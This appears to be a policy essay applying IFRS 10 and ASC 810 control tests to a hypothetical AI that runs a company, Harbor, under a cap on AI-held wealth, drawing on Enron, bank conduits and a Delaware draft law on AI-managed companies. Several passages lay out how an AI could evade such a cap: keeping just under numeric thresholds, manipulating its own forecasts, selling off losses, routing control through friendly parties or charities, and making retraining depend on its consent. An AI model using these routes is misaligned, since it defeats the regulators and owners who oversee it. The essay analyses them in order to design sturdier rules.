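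This test works better than the fixed 60 days in the US disclosure rule, because the right period depends on how quickly the other shareholders can act. If Harbor's note required 90 days' notice, or even 25, and the owner could hold a meeting within ten days, the note would give the AI no power. But the AI can convert the note at any time, so the note gives it power. The management contract gives it power separately.

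### Who gains and who loses

Under IFRS 10, returns include dividends, fees, changes in the value of an investment, and savings a party makes by combining the company's business with its own. Even fixed interest counts as a variable return, because the borrower might not pay it. A fixed fee for managing the company's assets also counts as variable.

Almost everyone with a contract therefore passes this step, including Harbor's bank. A party that receives nothing fails it, no matter how many decisions it makes. This is a serious problem when the test is applied to AI managers that work for nothing. The IASB reasoned that a party with no exposure to gains or losses can't benefit from its power.

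The AI's exposure is large, which matters at the next step. The AI receives 60% of the profit. If Harbor's assets lost $5m in value, the owner would lose $1m and the AI $4m before the bank lost anything. Exposure this large doesn't prove that a party has power, but it gives the party a strong reason to obtain it. The standard lists a right to more than half the returns with less than half the votes as one sign that a party may have obtained power.

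### Acting for itself or for someone else

A manager that makes every decision for a company still does not control it if the manager is an agent, a party engaged primarily to act for the benefit of others. To decide whether the manager is an agent or a principal, which acts for itself, the accountant considers how much authority the manager has, what rights others have over it, how it is paid, and what else it stands to gain or lose.

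Two rules can settle the matter early. If one party can remove the manager without giving a reason, and that right is substantive, the manager is an agent. If the manager's pay is out of proportion to its services, or its terms aren't customary for the work, it can't be an agent. Everything else is a matter of weight, which the standard illustrates with fund managers:

| Manager's fees | Manager's own stake | Who can remove the manager | Result |
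|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the fund's net assets | 10% | Nobody in practice | Agent |
| 1% of assets, plus 20% of profits if they reach a set level | 2% | A majority of investors, only for breach | Agent |
| The same | 20% | A majority of investors, only for breach | Possibly a principal |
| The same | 20% | An independent board that appoints the manager each year | Agent |
| 1% of assets, plus 10% of profits if they exceed a set level | 35% of the equity | A majority of many scattered investors, for any reason | Principal |

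The first manager works within narrow limits, and the next three have wide discretion. The fees in all five cases are in proportion to the work. In the fourth case, other managers in the industry could take over, so the board's right to choose a new one is substantive. In the fifth case, the investors can remove the manager for any reason, but the accountant gives little weight to this right because there are so many investors.

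The fifth manager is the most useful comparison for Harbor. Equity funds only 10% of the assets of the company it manages, so its 35% stake in the equity amounts to 3.5% of the assets. The manager is still a principal, because the equity takes the first losses and receives whatever is left after the lenders' interest. Harbor is a more extreme case, because the AI's note, which absorbs losses after the first $1m, equals 14% of Harbor's assets, and the AI also takes most of the profit.

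Harbor's AI is a principal on these facts. Its 60% share of profit is much larger than any of the fund managers' fees, and the owner can remove it only for a serious breach. It may also fail the test of customary terms, though nobody can yet say what is customary for an AI that runs a company. A clause requiring it to act in the owner's interest wouldn't change the answer. In the standard's last example, the sponsor of a lending vehicle is a principal because it covers some of the losses and receives any surplus, even though it has a duty to act in the best interest of all investors.

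The AI has power over Harbor, is exposed to variable returns from it, and can use that power to affect those returns, so it controls Harbor and would have to consolidate it. Its group accounts would show $51m of assets: Harbor's $50m and the AI's own $1m of cash. The note would disappear, because a group can't owe money to itself. After subtracting the $42m bank loan, the group would have net assets of $9m, of which $1m belongs to the human owner.

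The AI's own net wealth would therefore still be $8m. Consolidation raises the total only if the cap counts assets before debts. The IASB noticed this effect in an earlier debate about private equity firms, which wanted to report the market value of their stakes instead of consolidating the companies. It answered that a stake in a large company with heavy debts might be worth little, and that reporting only that value would hide the company's assets and debts.

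### Taking the contracts away one at a time

The conversion right can give the AI control on its own, but the management contract can do so only if it contains certain terms.

| What the AI has | Does it control Harbor? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both contracts, as described | Yes | It has power from each of them and takes most of the profit |
| The management contract and an ordinary $7m loan | Yes | The owner can't remove it at will, and 60% of profit makes it a principal |
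| The same, but the owner can dismiss it at any time | No | One party can remove it without a reason, so it is an agent |
| The convertible note without the management contract | Probably | It can take 80% of the votes before the owner can act |
| The same, but conversion takes 90 days | No | The owner can change Harbor's policies first |
| The management contract for a flat market fee, and an ordinary $7m loan | Unclear | The fee suggests an agent, but the AI bears most of any large loss |
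| The management contract for a flat market fee, and no loan | Probably not | It has little at stake, like the fund managers who are agents |
| An ordinary $7m loan alone | No | It has only protective rights |

The owner's right to dismiss the AI affects the result of the control test only after the AI loses its conversion right. As long as the AI can convert at any time, it can outvote an owner who tries to dismiss it, so the owner's right is probably not substantive. An examiner who read only the management contract would wrongly conclude that the AI was an agent, because the contract lets the owner dismiss it at will.

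The flat-fee cases show a weakness in using this test for a cap. An AI on an ordinary fee, with no loan to Harbor, could make every decision about $50m of assets for ten years without controlling the company under IFRS 10. This is sensible for investors, since the gains and losses belong to someone else and should appear in that party's accounts. It makes less sense for a government worried about what the AI might do with the assets.

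### People who hold rights for the AI

A party can also exercise power through others. IFRS 10 calls someone who acts on the investor's behalf a de facto agent, even if they have no contract saying so. The investor adds the agent's decision-making rights and its exposure to returns to its own. According to the standard, the following parties might be de facto agents:

- the investor's related parties, such as other companies in the same group
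- anyone who received their stake as a contribution or loan from the investor
- anyone who has agreed not to sell or pledge their stake without the investor's approval, unless both sides have that right on terms they agreed independently
- anyone who can't finance their operations without subordinated support from the investor, meaning money that ranks behind other debts
- a company in which the investor is involved and which has mostly the same directors or the same key managers
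- anyone with a close business relationship, such as a professional firm and an important client.

The accountant also has to consider how the parties deal with each other in practice, because being on the list is not enough to make someone a de facto agent.

Suppose the human owner had bought Harbor's shares with $1m borrowed from the AI. The owner would then be on the list, and if the AI could also tell the owner how to vote, it would have all the votes without converting the note. Under a cap of zero, a human would have to hold the note, but if the AI could direct when that person converted it, an accountant would likewise count the conversion right as the AI's.

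Someone who follows the AI's wishes voluntarily is much harder to deal with. The IASB's *Analysis of feedback* (2021), a staff summary of comments on the standard, quotes the International Organization of Securities Commissions on two investors who vote together, or privately intend to, though neither has any economic or contractual means of compelling the other. The organization couldn't see how such an informal understanding would give one of them power over the other's votes. By that reasoning, a human who always takes the AI's advice about Harbor, but could stop at any time, isn't the AI's agent.

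The IASB has since changed the standard's description of a de facto agent. Under the old wording, a party was a de facto agent if the investor, or whoever directed the investor, could make that party act for the investor. The IASB's *Determination of a 'De Facto Agent'* (2024) describes a person who directs two companies and can make either of them act for the other. Each company would have concluded that it controlled the same third company, although the IASB holds that no more than one party can control a company.

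The IASB's *Annual Improvements to IFRS Accounting Standards—Volume 11* (2024) addresses this problem by changing the test for a de facto agent, for accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2026. A party that the investor can direct is still a de facto agent. But if only those who direct the investor can direct the party, it "might also be" one, and the accountant has to decide whether it is. Almost all of the 37 organisations and individuals who commented agreed with the change, but some couldn't see how it would stop both companies from claiming control. The IASB staff didn't expect it to alter what companies do.

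A similar problem could easily arise with AIs. One developer might direct two of them, one with Harbor's management contract and the other with the convertible note. Accountants need to identify a single controller, because otherwise Harbor's assets would appear in two sets of accounts. A cap doesn't need a single controller, just as it didn't for overlapping stakes under the 60-day rule, so a drafter could count Harbor against both AIs. The old wording may suit that purpose better than the new.

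### When the answer changes

A party has to reassess control whenever the facts suggest a change in its power, its returns or the link between them, without waiting for the end of the financial year. It may gain or lose control without doing anything. For example, if the AI had no conversion right, and Harbor's owner could dismiss it at will for the first three years but only for a serious breach after that, the AI would gain control when the three years ended. It would lose control if it were no longer entitled to any returns.

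A change in market conditions doesn't change the assessment of control unless it affects one of the three elements of control or the overall relationship between a principal and its agent. This prevents a company from moving in and out of a group every time its share price changes. A cap on AI-held wealth needs a similar rule. Without one, an AI holding an option that is slightly unprofitable to exercise could break the law just because the share price rose.

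A broken loan covenant is harder to assess. In 2013, the committee that interprets the standards decided that a breach may require reassessing control if it lets the lender use new rights, but that the result depends on the facts. Some accountants told the IASB that they find this hard to judge when the lender doesn't use those rights and the previous managers stay on. If Harbor broke a covenant and the bank could then replace the AI, the accountant would have to reconsider the bank's position as well as the AI's.

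### Why IFRS 10 has no fixed threshold

IFRS 10 replaced two rules that were hard to reconcile. The main one defined control as the power to govern a company's policies. The other, for companies with a single narrow purpose, gave more weight to who had most of the benefits or risks. The IASB explained that assessing control sometimes meant just calculating whether a party had a majority of the risks, and that this sharp line let companies arrange their contracts to fall on the side they preferred. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, G20 leaders and others asked the board to review the rules on companies that investors had kept off their balance sheets.

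The board considered defining power as a legal or contractual right to direct the company. Supporters argued that this would need less judgement and give more consistent answers, and that a party's status shouldn't depend on whether other shareholders vote. Some feared that without such a definition, a party with only 10% or 15% of the votes might have to collect a lot of information about the other shareholders, then consolidate the company because they were scattered.

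The board accepted that a legal test would need less judgement but rejected it, because a party could then leave out companies that it controlled in practice. It also declined to set the threshold at 50% of the votes, because countries protect shareholders differently and the same percentage can carry more power in one country than in another. Calculating each party's share of the risks would be complicated and hard to audit, and it might identify the wrong party as the one in control.

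These arguments are stronger for a cap on AI-held wealth than for accounting. A company chooses its contracts for many reasons besides the accounting result. An AI close to its cap would have a direct reason to stay just below any numerical threshold in the law, and it could easily draft and compare a thousand versions of a contract.

### How consistently accountants apply it

The IASB reviewed IFRS 10 and two related standards between 2019 and 2022. Its *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 10, IFRS 11 and IFRS 12* (2022) concluded that all three were "working as intended". Most respondents to the questions about control said that IFRS 10 lets them identify it, though many added that doing so takes judgement. The board took no further action on this subject, and none of the five matters it listed as low priorities concerned the definition of control.

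The evidence behind this conclusion is fairly weak on whether companies apply the test consistently. It came mainly from 84 comment letters, a series of meetings and existing academic research. Only four of the letters were from users of accounts, while 28 were from companies that prepare accounts or from their industry bodies. People who apply a test seldom know whether someone else would have reached a different answer, though they can say whether they were able to reach one themselves.

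The detailed comments in the IASB staff's summary are less reassuring. Some respondents couldn't tell whether a party that can only veto budgets and senior appointments might have power. Others found it hard to classify the rights of franchisors, which sometimes set prices, choose suppliers and appoint managers. Eight respondents said it was unclear whether to identify the most important activity over a company's whole life or separately at each stage. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales gave the example of a company that develops, makes and sells a product, with a different investor in charge of each activity. All three are essential and depend on one another, so it is hard to say which matters most.

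The accounting firm BDO reported that companies and regulators in some countries had turned the fund manager examples in IFRS 10 into numerical thresholds. They treat a manager who receives less than 22% of a fund's profits as an agent and one who receives more than 37% as a principal, and they use judgement only in between. The lower figure appears to come from the example of a manager with a 20% performance fee and a 2% stake, who receives 20% of the profit plus 2% of the remaining 80%, or 21.6%. The same calculation for the manager with a 20% stake gives 36%.

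These informal thresholds bring back the problem the board had tried to remove. Suppose Harbor's AI gave up its note and reduced its share of profit from 60% to 21%. Accountants who apply the 22% rule strictly would then classify it as an agent, although it would still make all the same decisions. Many respondents also wanted guidance on whether to count a manager's fee before or after the cost of providing the service. An AI that spent most of its fee on computing power could have a large share of the profit if the fee is counted before that cost, but a small share if it is counted after.

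The best statistical evidence comes from Bedford, Bugeja and Nelson's study of 500 Australian companies. The IASB's *Academic literature review update* (2021) reports their finding that companies consolidated fewer subsidiaries after IFRS 10 took effect, including fewer in which the parent had less than half the votes. This is surprising because the standard was meant to identify control without a majority.

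The study also found that clients of the four largest accounting firms consolidated fewer subsidiaries than clients of other firms, a difference that didn't exist before. Companies whose chief executives owned more of the shares had been less likely to consolidate subsidiaries without a majority of the votes, and became more likely to do so. This suggests that the result of the test depends partly on who applies it, but it doesn't prove that two accountants would disagree about the same contracts, because different auditors may have different kinds of client.

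ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, agreed that the lack of "bright lines" requires a lot of judgement in some situations, but said the industry had developed accepted ways of dealing with them. The IASB encouraged anyone needing more guidance to send questions to its interpretations committee. Later work has mostly extended the same approach, apart from the change to the rule on de facto agents. In the IASB's *Towards an Exposure Draft*, staff recommended using the IFRS 10 definition of control in the simpler standard for smaller companies, which might include one like Harbor.

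This much disagreement is probably tolerable in accounts, because a reader who doubts a company's judgement can look at its other disclosures, and a mistake usually leads to a correction. But an AI that exceeded its cap might have to sell its property, and it could fairly object if another examiner would have cleared it. IFRS 10 also leaves the first judgement to the investor, with an auditor to check it. Under a cap, the investor would be the AI, so the law would have to require someone else to decide whether it controls Harbor.

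## Testing for control under the US variable-interest rules

American companies use ASC 810, which has two tests of control. Under the voting model, whoever owns more than half the votes has control. The variable-interest model is for companies where counting votes is likely to identify the wrong party as the one in control, such as Harbor, whose only voter has put in $1m while an outsider makes the decisions. This second model was a response to the collapse of Enron, a Texas energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

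### Enron and the 3% convention

In the late 1990s Enron bought pipelines, power plants and other assets that wouldn't earn much for years. More debt on its balance sheet would have threatened its credit rating, so it put many investments into separate entities and left them out of its accounts. Accountants allowed this for a special purpose entity, a company or partnership with a narrow purpose, if an independent owner controlled it, contributed at least 3% of the entity's capital and kept that money at risk throughout. The 3% figure came from SEC staff, who meant it as a minimum.

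*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written for Enron's board, describes how a partnership called Chewco failed this test. Since 1993 Enron had jointly controlled an investment partnership, JEDI, with the pension fund for California's public employees, so Enron didn't consolidate it. When the pension fund agreed in 1997 to give up its stake for $383m, Enron needed a new partner to keep JEDI's debts off its balance sheet. Enron helped set up Chewco to buy the stake and put an Enron employee, Michael Kopper, in charge.

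| Chewco's money | Amount | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | $240m | Barclays, with a guarantee from Enron |
| Advance | $132m | JEDI, the partnership Chewco was buying into |
| Equity | $11.5m | About $125,000 from Kopper, and the rest from Barclays |

The equity was almost exactly 3% of the total, but Chewco had found no outside investors. Barclays lent $11.4m to two companies that passed it on to Chewco as equity. The documents called the loans "certificates" and the interest "yield", so that the bank could record a loan and Enron could record an investment. Barclays then asked for $6.6m in cash as security, and the money came from JEDI. Because money that a lender can recover from a cash deposit isn't at risk, at most $4.9m of Chewco's equity qualified, or about 1.3% of its capital.

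In November 2001, less than a month before it went bankrupt, Enron announced that it would retroactively consolidate Chewco and JEDI from 1997. According to Powers and colleagues, the consolidation reduced reported profit by a total of $405m over four years and increased reported debt by between $561m and $711m in each of those years.

Enron fell only $6.6m short of meeting the rule. Powers testified to the U.S. Senate (*Senate Hearing 107-773*) that Enron could have kept debts like these off its balance sheet if it had structured the deals correctly. An investment of $11.5m from a genuine outsider would have been enough to hide a $383m purchase, most of which Enron had guaranteed. Harbor's $1m of equity is 2% of its assets, so its human owner could have met the old convention by adding $500,000. That would have barely changed who ran Harbor or who would lose money if it failed.

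### Which stakes count

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, replaced the 3% convention in January 2003 with an interpretation known as FIN 46. FASB has amended it several times, and it is now part of ASC 810.

The accountant first asks whether the party has a variable interest, a stake whose value changes with the value of the company's net assets. BDO's *Control and Consolidation Under ASC 810* (2024) explains that a company's assets generally create gains and losses, while its debts and shares absorb them. At Harbor, the buildings and stock create the risk. The owner's shares, the AI's note and the bank's loan all absorb some of it, although the bank would lose nothing until the assets fell by $8m.

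Guarantees, options, leases, licences, supply contracts and unwritten commitments can also be variable interests. If everyone involved expects the AI to cover the bank's losses, the AI may have an implicit variable interest even though no contract requires it to cover them.

A manager's fee is a variable interest unless it meets all of these conditions:

- the fee is in proportion to the work
- the contract has only terms that are customary for similar services between independent parties
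- the manager has no other stake that would absorb more than an insignificant amount of the company's expected losses or receive more than an insignificant amount of its expected gains.

Until 2015 the rules set three more conditions, including that the fee be small compared with the company's expected performance. FASB dropped them because they were making hired managers consolidate funds they ran for other people. A large fee can now avoid counting as a variable interest if it is a normal price for the work.

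The AI's fee from Harbor counts as a variable interest because the AI also holds a $7m note. If the AI held no note and received an ordinary market fee, it would have no variable interest and would never have to consolidate Harbor.

### Whether Harbor is a variable interest entity

The next step concerns the company. A company is a variable interest entity (VIE) if it has any one of five characteristics that BDO lists:

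| Characteristic | Does Harbor have it? |
|---|---|
| Too little equity to finance the business without other support that takes losses before ordinary lenders | Yes, as the calculation below shows |
| Shareholders as a group lack power over the most important activities | Yes, because the AI directs them and the owner can remove it only for a serious breach |
| Shareholders as a group don't have to absorb the expected losses | No, because nobody protects the owner from losing the first $1m |
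| Shareholders as a group have no right to the expected gains | No, because the owner keeps 40% of any profit, without an upper limit |
| Votes are out of proportion to economic stakes, and nearly all the company's activity is for an investor with too few votes | Probably not, if Harbor trades mainly with outsiders |

The AI's right to convert doesn't count as a limit on the owner's gains. FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) explains that people who exercise options or convert debt become additional shareholders.

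"Expected losses" is a technical term, and even a company that expects a good profit has some. The accountant lists the possible results, gives each a probability and finds the average. Expected losses are the shortfalls below that average, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose Harbor's assets could be worth $58m, $50m or $42m at the end of the year, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Leaving out interest to keep the figures simple, the average is:

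(0.3 × $58m) + (0.4 × $50m) + (0.3 × $42m) = $50m

Only the last result is below the average, by $8m, so expected losses are:

0.3 × $8m = $2.4m

Harbor's equity is $1m, which isn't enough to absorb $2.4m. The remaining losses fall on whoever ranks next:

| Party | Loss if assets fall to $42m | Share of expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Human owner | $1m | $0.3m, or 12.5% |
| AI, through its note | $7m | $2.1m, or 87.5% |
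| Bank | Nothing | Nothing |

The AI would also receive most of the gains. If assets rose to $58m, it would take $4.8m of the $8m profit under its contract. It could then convert the $7m note into 80% of the remaining $11.2m of equity, a stake worth $8.96m. Its total gain would be $6.76m, or 84.5% of the $8m.

The result is sensitive to the forecast. If the possible values were $53m, $50m and $47m, with the same probabilities, expected losses would be $900,000 and Harbor's equity would cover them. The AI writes Harbor's forecast, so it can choose the result within limits. As a safeguard, ASC 810 presumes that equity below 10% of assets is insufficient unless there is good evidence otherwise. Harbor would also still be a VIE whatever the forecast, because its owner lacks power.

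FASB closed the gap that Chewco had tried to use. Under this test, equity doesn't count as at risk if the company or someone else involved with it gave or lent the shareholder the money. If the AI had lent the human owner $1m to buy the shares, Harbor would have no equity at risk. This rule helps an examiner who suspects that a human shareholder is a front.

Some of ASC 810's exemptions would be dangerous in a cap on AI-held wealth. The standard excludes many ordinary businesses from the VIE model, but not when the party under examination supplies more than half of the equity and other loss-absorbing money. The AI supplies $7m of Harbor's $8m, so it couldn't use this exemption. Most not-for-profit organisations are also excluded, unless a business is using one to avoid the VIE model. An AI that ran a charity with a large endowment would therefore probably escape a cap that copied this exemption.

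The timing of the test is also a problem. According to BDO, an accountant decides whether a company is a VIE when a party first becomes involved with it, and reconsiders only after certain events, such as a restructuring of the company's debt. Losses alone don't turn a company into a VIE. If Harbor had started with plenty of equity and lost nearly all of it under the AI's management, an accountant might still decide who controls Harbor by counting votes.

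### Selling the losses

FIN 46 also used expected losses to identify the party that had to consolidate, called the primary beneficiary. This was whoever would absorb most of the expected losses or, if nobody would, whoever would receive most of the expected gains. With 87.5% of the expected losses, Harbor's AI would have been the primary beneficiary.

The AI could also have easily avoided having to put Harbor in its accounts. Suppose it sold $4.1m of its note to a hedge fund, on terms that made the fund's part take losses before the AI's. If assets fell to $42m, the owner would lose $1m, the fund $4.1m and the AI $2.9m. The fund would have 51% of the expected losses, so it would have to put Harbor in its accounts. The AI would have 36%, and it would still run the company and take 60% of the profit.

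Banks did much the same with commercial-paper conduits. A conduit is an entity, usually sponsored by a bank, that buys assets such as unpaid customer invoices from other companies. It raises the money by selling commercial paper, which is debt due within a few months. The bank earns fees and promises to cover losses, or to lend to the conduit if investors stop buying the paper. Citigroup's conduits alone held about $55bn of assets in 2003.

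GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* describes a solution that accountants and bankers found, in which the conduit sold an "expected loss note" to a hedge fund. The fund lost part of its money each time an asset defaulted. Under FIN 46, losses took priority over gains, so the fund became the primary beneficiary even if the bank kept some of the profit. Hedge funds didn't mind, because bank regulators didn't set their capital requirements. Four or five sponsors had completed the paperwork for such deals before companies had to report under the new rule.

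The notes could be small. If a conduit's expected losses are 0.2% of its assets, and the buyer of a note of that size wants 25% a year, the note costs 0.05% of the assets a year, or $50,000 for every $100m. Mellon Financial's conduit had never come close to a loss in 12 years, so the obvious estimate of its expected losses was zero, but its accountants wouldn't accept that. Mellon assumed that every borrower whose credit rating fell would default, then ran thousands of simulations until it had a figure that satisfied its auditors.

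A small note can absorb most of a conduit's average loss but only a small part of a severe loss. A conduit with $1bn of assets might have a 90% chance of losing nothing in a year, a 9% chance of losing $10m and a 1% chance of losing $60m. Its average loss is $1.5m a year. A hedge fund whose note covers the first $10m of losses bears $1m of that average, or two-thirds. But if the conduit loses $60m, the fund loses $10m and the bank loses the other $50m.

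In *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, Bens and Monahan (2008) studied how conduit sponsors responded to FIN 46 and an equivalent Canadian guideline. The volume of conduit paper began to fall when FASB first proposed the rule, well before banks had to apply it. Most of the fall came from North American banks, which also entered into costly restructuring deals to avoid consolidating their conduits.

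The difference between North American banks and other sponsors is good evidence that the accounting caused at least part of the decline, since a general loss of interest in conduits should have affected sponsors everywhere. It isn't conclusive, because a weak American economy could also have reduced the demand for this kind of finance. The timing also shows that if legislators debate a cap on AI-held wealth for a year before it applies, an AI can spend that year rearranging its contracts.

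The decline didn't last. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2012), in *Securitization Without Risk Transfer*, put the conduit paper outstanding at $650bn in January 2004 and $1.3tn by the summer of 2007. When the financial crisis began, investors stopped buying the paper and the banks' promises fell due. Acharya and colleagues found that the banks, not outside investors, bore most of the losses. Banks with more exposure to conduits also had lower stock returns at the start of the crisis. The party that in theory bore most of the expected losses often didn't bear most of the actual losses.

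### The 2009 test

In 2009 FASB stopped asking who bears most of the expected losses. Under the rule in *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17*, which is still the basis of the test, a party is the primary beneficiary if it has both:

- power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the company's economic performance
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could potentially be significant to the company.

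Several parties often have significant exposure, but at most one has power, so selling the losses is much less useful. If Harbor's AI sold $4.1m of its note to a hedge fund today, the fund would bear 51% of the expected losses but couldn't set a price or hire a manager. The AI would still have power and significant exposure, so it would have to consolidate Harbor. Expected losses still help show whether a company's equity is too thin, but they no longer determine who controls it.

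FASB kept the condition about exposure so that the test wouldn't catch managers who run a company entirely for other people. It set no percentage for "significant". The accountant considers how much risk the party bears, what the company was designed to do and why the party holds its stake. The word "potentially" extends the condition to unlikely outcomes, such as a bank having to keep its promise to rescue a conduit, which had barely affected the earlier calculation of averages.

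Unused and conditional powers count, as under IFRS 10. The accountant also ignores any term that has no real effect on who has power or exposure. Enron had used such a term when it "hedged" its investments with entities called the Raptors. Their main asset was Enron's own stock, so Enron would only have been paying itself. In the Senate hearing, Powers quoted notes on the Raptors from a board finance committee meeting: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P+L volatility."

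A right to dismiss the manager takes away the manager's power only if one party, together with its related parties and de facto agents, can use it alone. Harbor has a single owner, so a right to dismiss the AI at will would normally count. If ten unrelated people owned Harbor equally and six of them had to agree, the right wouldn't count, even if six of them could easily meet.

Consolidation requires power as well as exposure, so Amazon can hold a stake in Anthropic worth tens of billions of dollars without consolidating the company.

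### How banks responded to the power test

Dou, Ryan and Xie (2018) report in *The Real Effects of FAS 166/167* that the new rule and a companion standard on when a bank can treat loans as sold brought an estimated $811bn of assets onto banks' balance sheets from 2010. Most of these were loans that banks had packaged together and financed by selling securities to investors. Banks that had to recognise more of these assets cut their mortgage approval rates more and sold a larger share of the mortgages they made.

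Other banks gave up some power. When a bank packages mortgages, somebody has to collect the payments and decide what to do about borrowers who fall behind. Those decisions can determine how much investors lose, so the party that makes them is likely to have power. *Have SFAS 166 and SFAS 167 improved the financial reporting for securitizations?* found that banks, particularly those with little capital, handed these functions to third parties and so kept the assets off their balance sheets. The study treats this as legitimate and consistent with the purpose of the standards.

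This is a better outcome than the trade in expected loss notes, because a bank that gave another company charge of its bad loans lost some control. Selling a note only changed a calculation, and the bank kept running the conduit. An AI that responded to a cap by handing decisions to another company would be serving the law's purpose, as long as that company was independent. But if the AI chose a friendly company, or one that relied on its advice for every decision, it would keep most of its control.

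### Related parties

ASC 810 has rules for cases where different members of a group hold the power and the exposure. Its list of de facto agents is close to the one in IFRS 10 but adds a party's own officers, employees and directors. The result depends heavily on how the parties are connected, as BDO's flowchart shows.

A party that has power counts its share of any stake held through a related party. Suppose the AI ran Harbor for a market fee and owned 30% of a fund that held the $7m note. The note bears $2.1m of Harbor's expected losses, so the AI's share is $630,000, or 26% of the total. That share is probably significant, so the AI would have to consolidate Harbor.

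If the parties are under common control, the accountant considers them together. Suppose one developer controls two AIs. One runs Harbor and owns a very small stake in it, and the other holds the note. Neither alone has both power and significant exposure, but together they do. The accountant must then choose the AI most closely associated with Harbor, based on which of them acts for the other, how Harbor's business relates to each of theirs, how much risk each bears and how Harbor was designed. As under IFRS 10, only one of them would include Harbor in its accounts.

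The rules are much weaker when the parties are friendly but nobody controls both. Suppose an investor holds the note and has promised not to sell it without the AI's approval, which may make the investor a de facto agent. The AI runs Harbor for a market fee and has no stake in the investor. Neither would consolidate Harbor unless nearly all of its activities were for the investor's benefit. IFRS 10 is stricter here because it adds a de facto agent's rights and exposure to those of the party it acts for.

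Chewco partly fit this description. In December 1997 Kopper transferred his interest in Chewco's limited partner to William Dodson, whom Enron's finance staff later knew to be his domestic partner. Powers and colleagues couldn't say with confidence that Enron controlled Chewco, even though Kopper managed it, partly because he may have been too junior for his actions to count as Enron's. A rule for AIs that relied on the seniority of the people involved would be just as easy to get around.

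### Where ASC 810 and IFRS 10 disagree

The two standards now have similar definitions of power, and both reach the same answer for Harbor as described. They come apart when the AI has only some of its contracts:

| What the AI has | Control under IFRS 10? | Primary beneficiary under ASC 810? |
|---|---|---|
| Both contracts, as described | Yes | Yes |
| Both contracts, but the owner can dismiss it at any time | Yes | Unclear |
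| The convertible note alone | Probably | Probably not, until it converts |
| The management contract for a flat market fee, and an ordinary $7m loan | Unclear | Yes |
| The management contract for a flat market fee, and no loan | Probably not | No |

The biggest difference between IFRS 10 and the US rules is how they treat unexercised options and conversion rights. IFRS 10 counts them if they are substantive. The US voting model counts only existing shares, so a note convertible into 80% of a company adds no votes until the holder converts it. The VIE model leaves more room for judgement, but ASC 810 has no general rule that treats potential votes as votes. If Harbor's AI held only the note, it would have significant exposure, but the human owner would normally have power because the owner can still cast every vote.

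The IFRS 10 treatment is clearly better for a cap, because Harbor's AI can influence the owner without ever converting its note. American accountants still have a reasonable case for counting only existing shares, since doing so leads to fewer disputes about whether a price is attractive or a notice period is too long.

An AI that manages Harbor for a market fee and also lends it $7m is an unclear case under IFRS 10. ASC 810 is stricter and leaves little to judgment here, because the loan bears 87.5% of the expected losses and nobody can remove the AI at will.

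The US approach also has a gap between its two models. An AI with 48% of the votes among thousands of small shareholders has power under IFRS 10. But if the company has plenty of equity and isn't a VIE, an American accountant applies the voting model, under which the AI lacks control because it lacks a majority. IFRS 10 uses one definition for every company, so the test doesn't depend on how much a company has borrowed.

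FASB has had a research project on whether a single model could replace the two. In May 2025 it made a narrower change to how accountants decide which company is the buyer in a merger where a VIE is acquired mainly through an exchange of shares. It did not change the test for the primary beneficiary.

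## Where the accounting tests fail when the controller is an AI

Under both accounting tests, the AI controls Harbor, largely because it owns a $7m note and takes 60% of the profit. But an AI doesn't need a note or a share of the profit to run a company. Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, is considering a law under which an AI would make all of a company's business decisions and receive none of its profit.

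### Delaware's draft law

A Delaware state committee that had spent a year studying the business uses of AI proposed a law in June 2026, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). The law would create a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would have an AI agent manage each AIC and would allow AICs any lawful purpose except banking.

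Each AIC has a single owner, called the member, who can be a person or a Delaware company but not another AIC. The draft divides the powers between them:

| Matter | The AI | The member |
|---|---|---|
| Running the business | Makes the decisions and keeps a signed record of each action | Takes over only while the company has no AI manager |
| Profits and losses | No share | All the profit, and a duty to add money if the company's capital falls too low |
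| Payments to the member | May order them | May order them |
| Lawsuits to enforce the company's rights | No power to sue | The only party that may sue in the company's name |
| The AI's training and abilities | No stated power | May change them |
| Closing the company | No stated power | May close it, and takes what is left after the debts |

The draft has no clause on dismissing the AI, but in practice the member can switch it off and choose another. An applicant must swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the AI. If a company has no manager, the member must choose a new AI within 30 days and run the business until then.

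AICs would at first exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt a business from particular rules. The trial would last 30 months, and each company's test could last up to 24. Only companies and other organisations could apply, although the general definition of a member includes individuals. An AIC could test its business only with other organisations. In *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Quinn (2026) illustrates what an AI can already manage with Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI called Luna sets prices and hires staff. Under these rules, the shop couldn't serve ordinary shoppers.

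### Why both tests point to the member

Suppose Harbor becomes an AIC. The AI gives up its note and its share of the profit, and the human owner, now the member, replaces the note with new equity. Harbor still has $50m of assets and a $42m bank loan, but it now also has $8m of equity, all owned by the member. The AI makes the same decisions as before.

Under IFRS 10, the AI doesn't control this company because it has no variable returns. Even if it received a fee, it would probably be an agent, because a single party can remove it without giving a reason. The member has power through its right to replace the AI and receives every gain and loss.

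ASC 810 leads to the same result. The AI has no stake and no fee, so it has no variable interest and can't be the primary beneficiary. The member owns all the equity and can replace the manager, so the member would consolidate Harbor under either US model.

The member could have more than its $8m at risk. An AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum set by Delaware's Secretary of State, and the member has to add money when they don't. Suppose the minimum is $2m and Harbor's assets fall from $50m to $42m. The company still owes $42m, so it needs assets of more than $44m, and the member must put in just over $2m on top of the $8m it has lost. Harbor's creditors could enforce this duty, which, read literally, is hard to reconcile with the draft's provision that members aren't liable for the company's debts.

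The member could also sign away some of its powers. The operating agreement, the company's internal contract, can't change the rule that the AI manages the business, but the member's right to close the company isn't on the list of things the agreement can't change. The agreement also sets the conditions for amending it and must include a summary of the AI's training. If that summary were very detailed and amendments needed the AI's consent, the member might not be able to retrain the AI without its consent.

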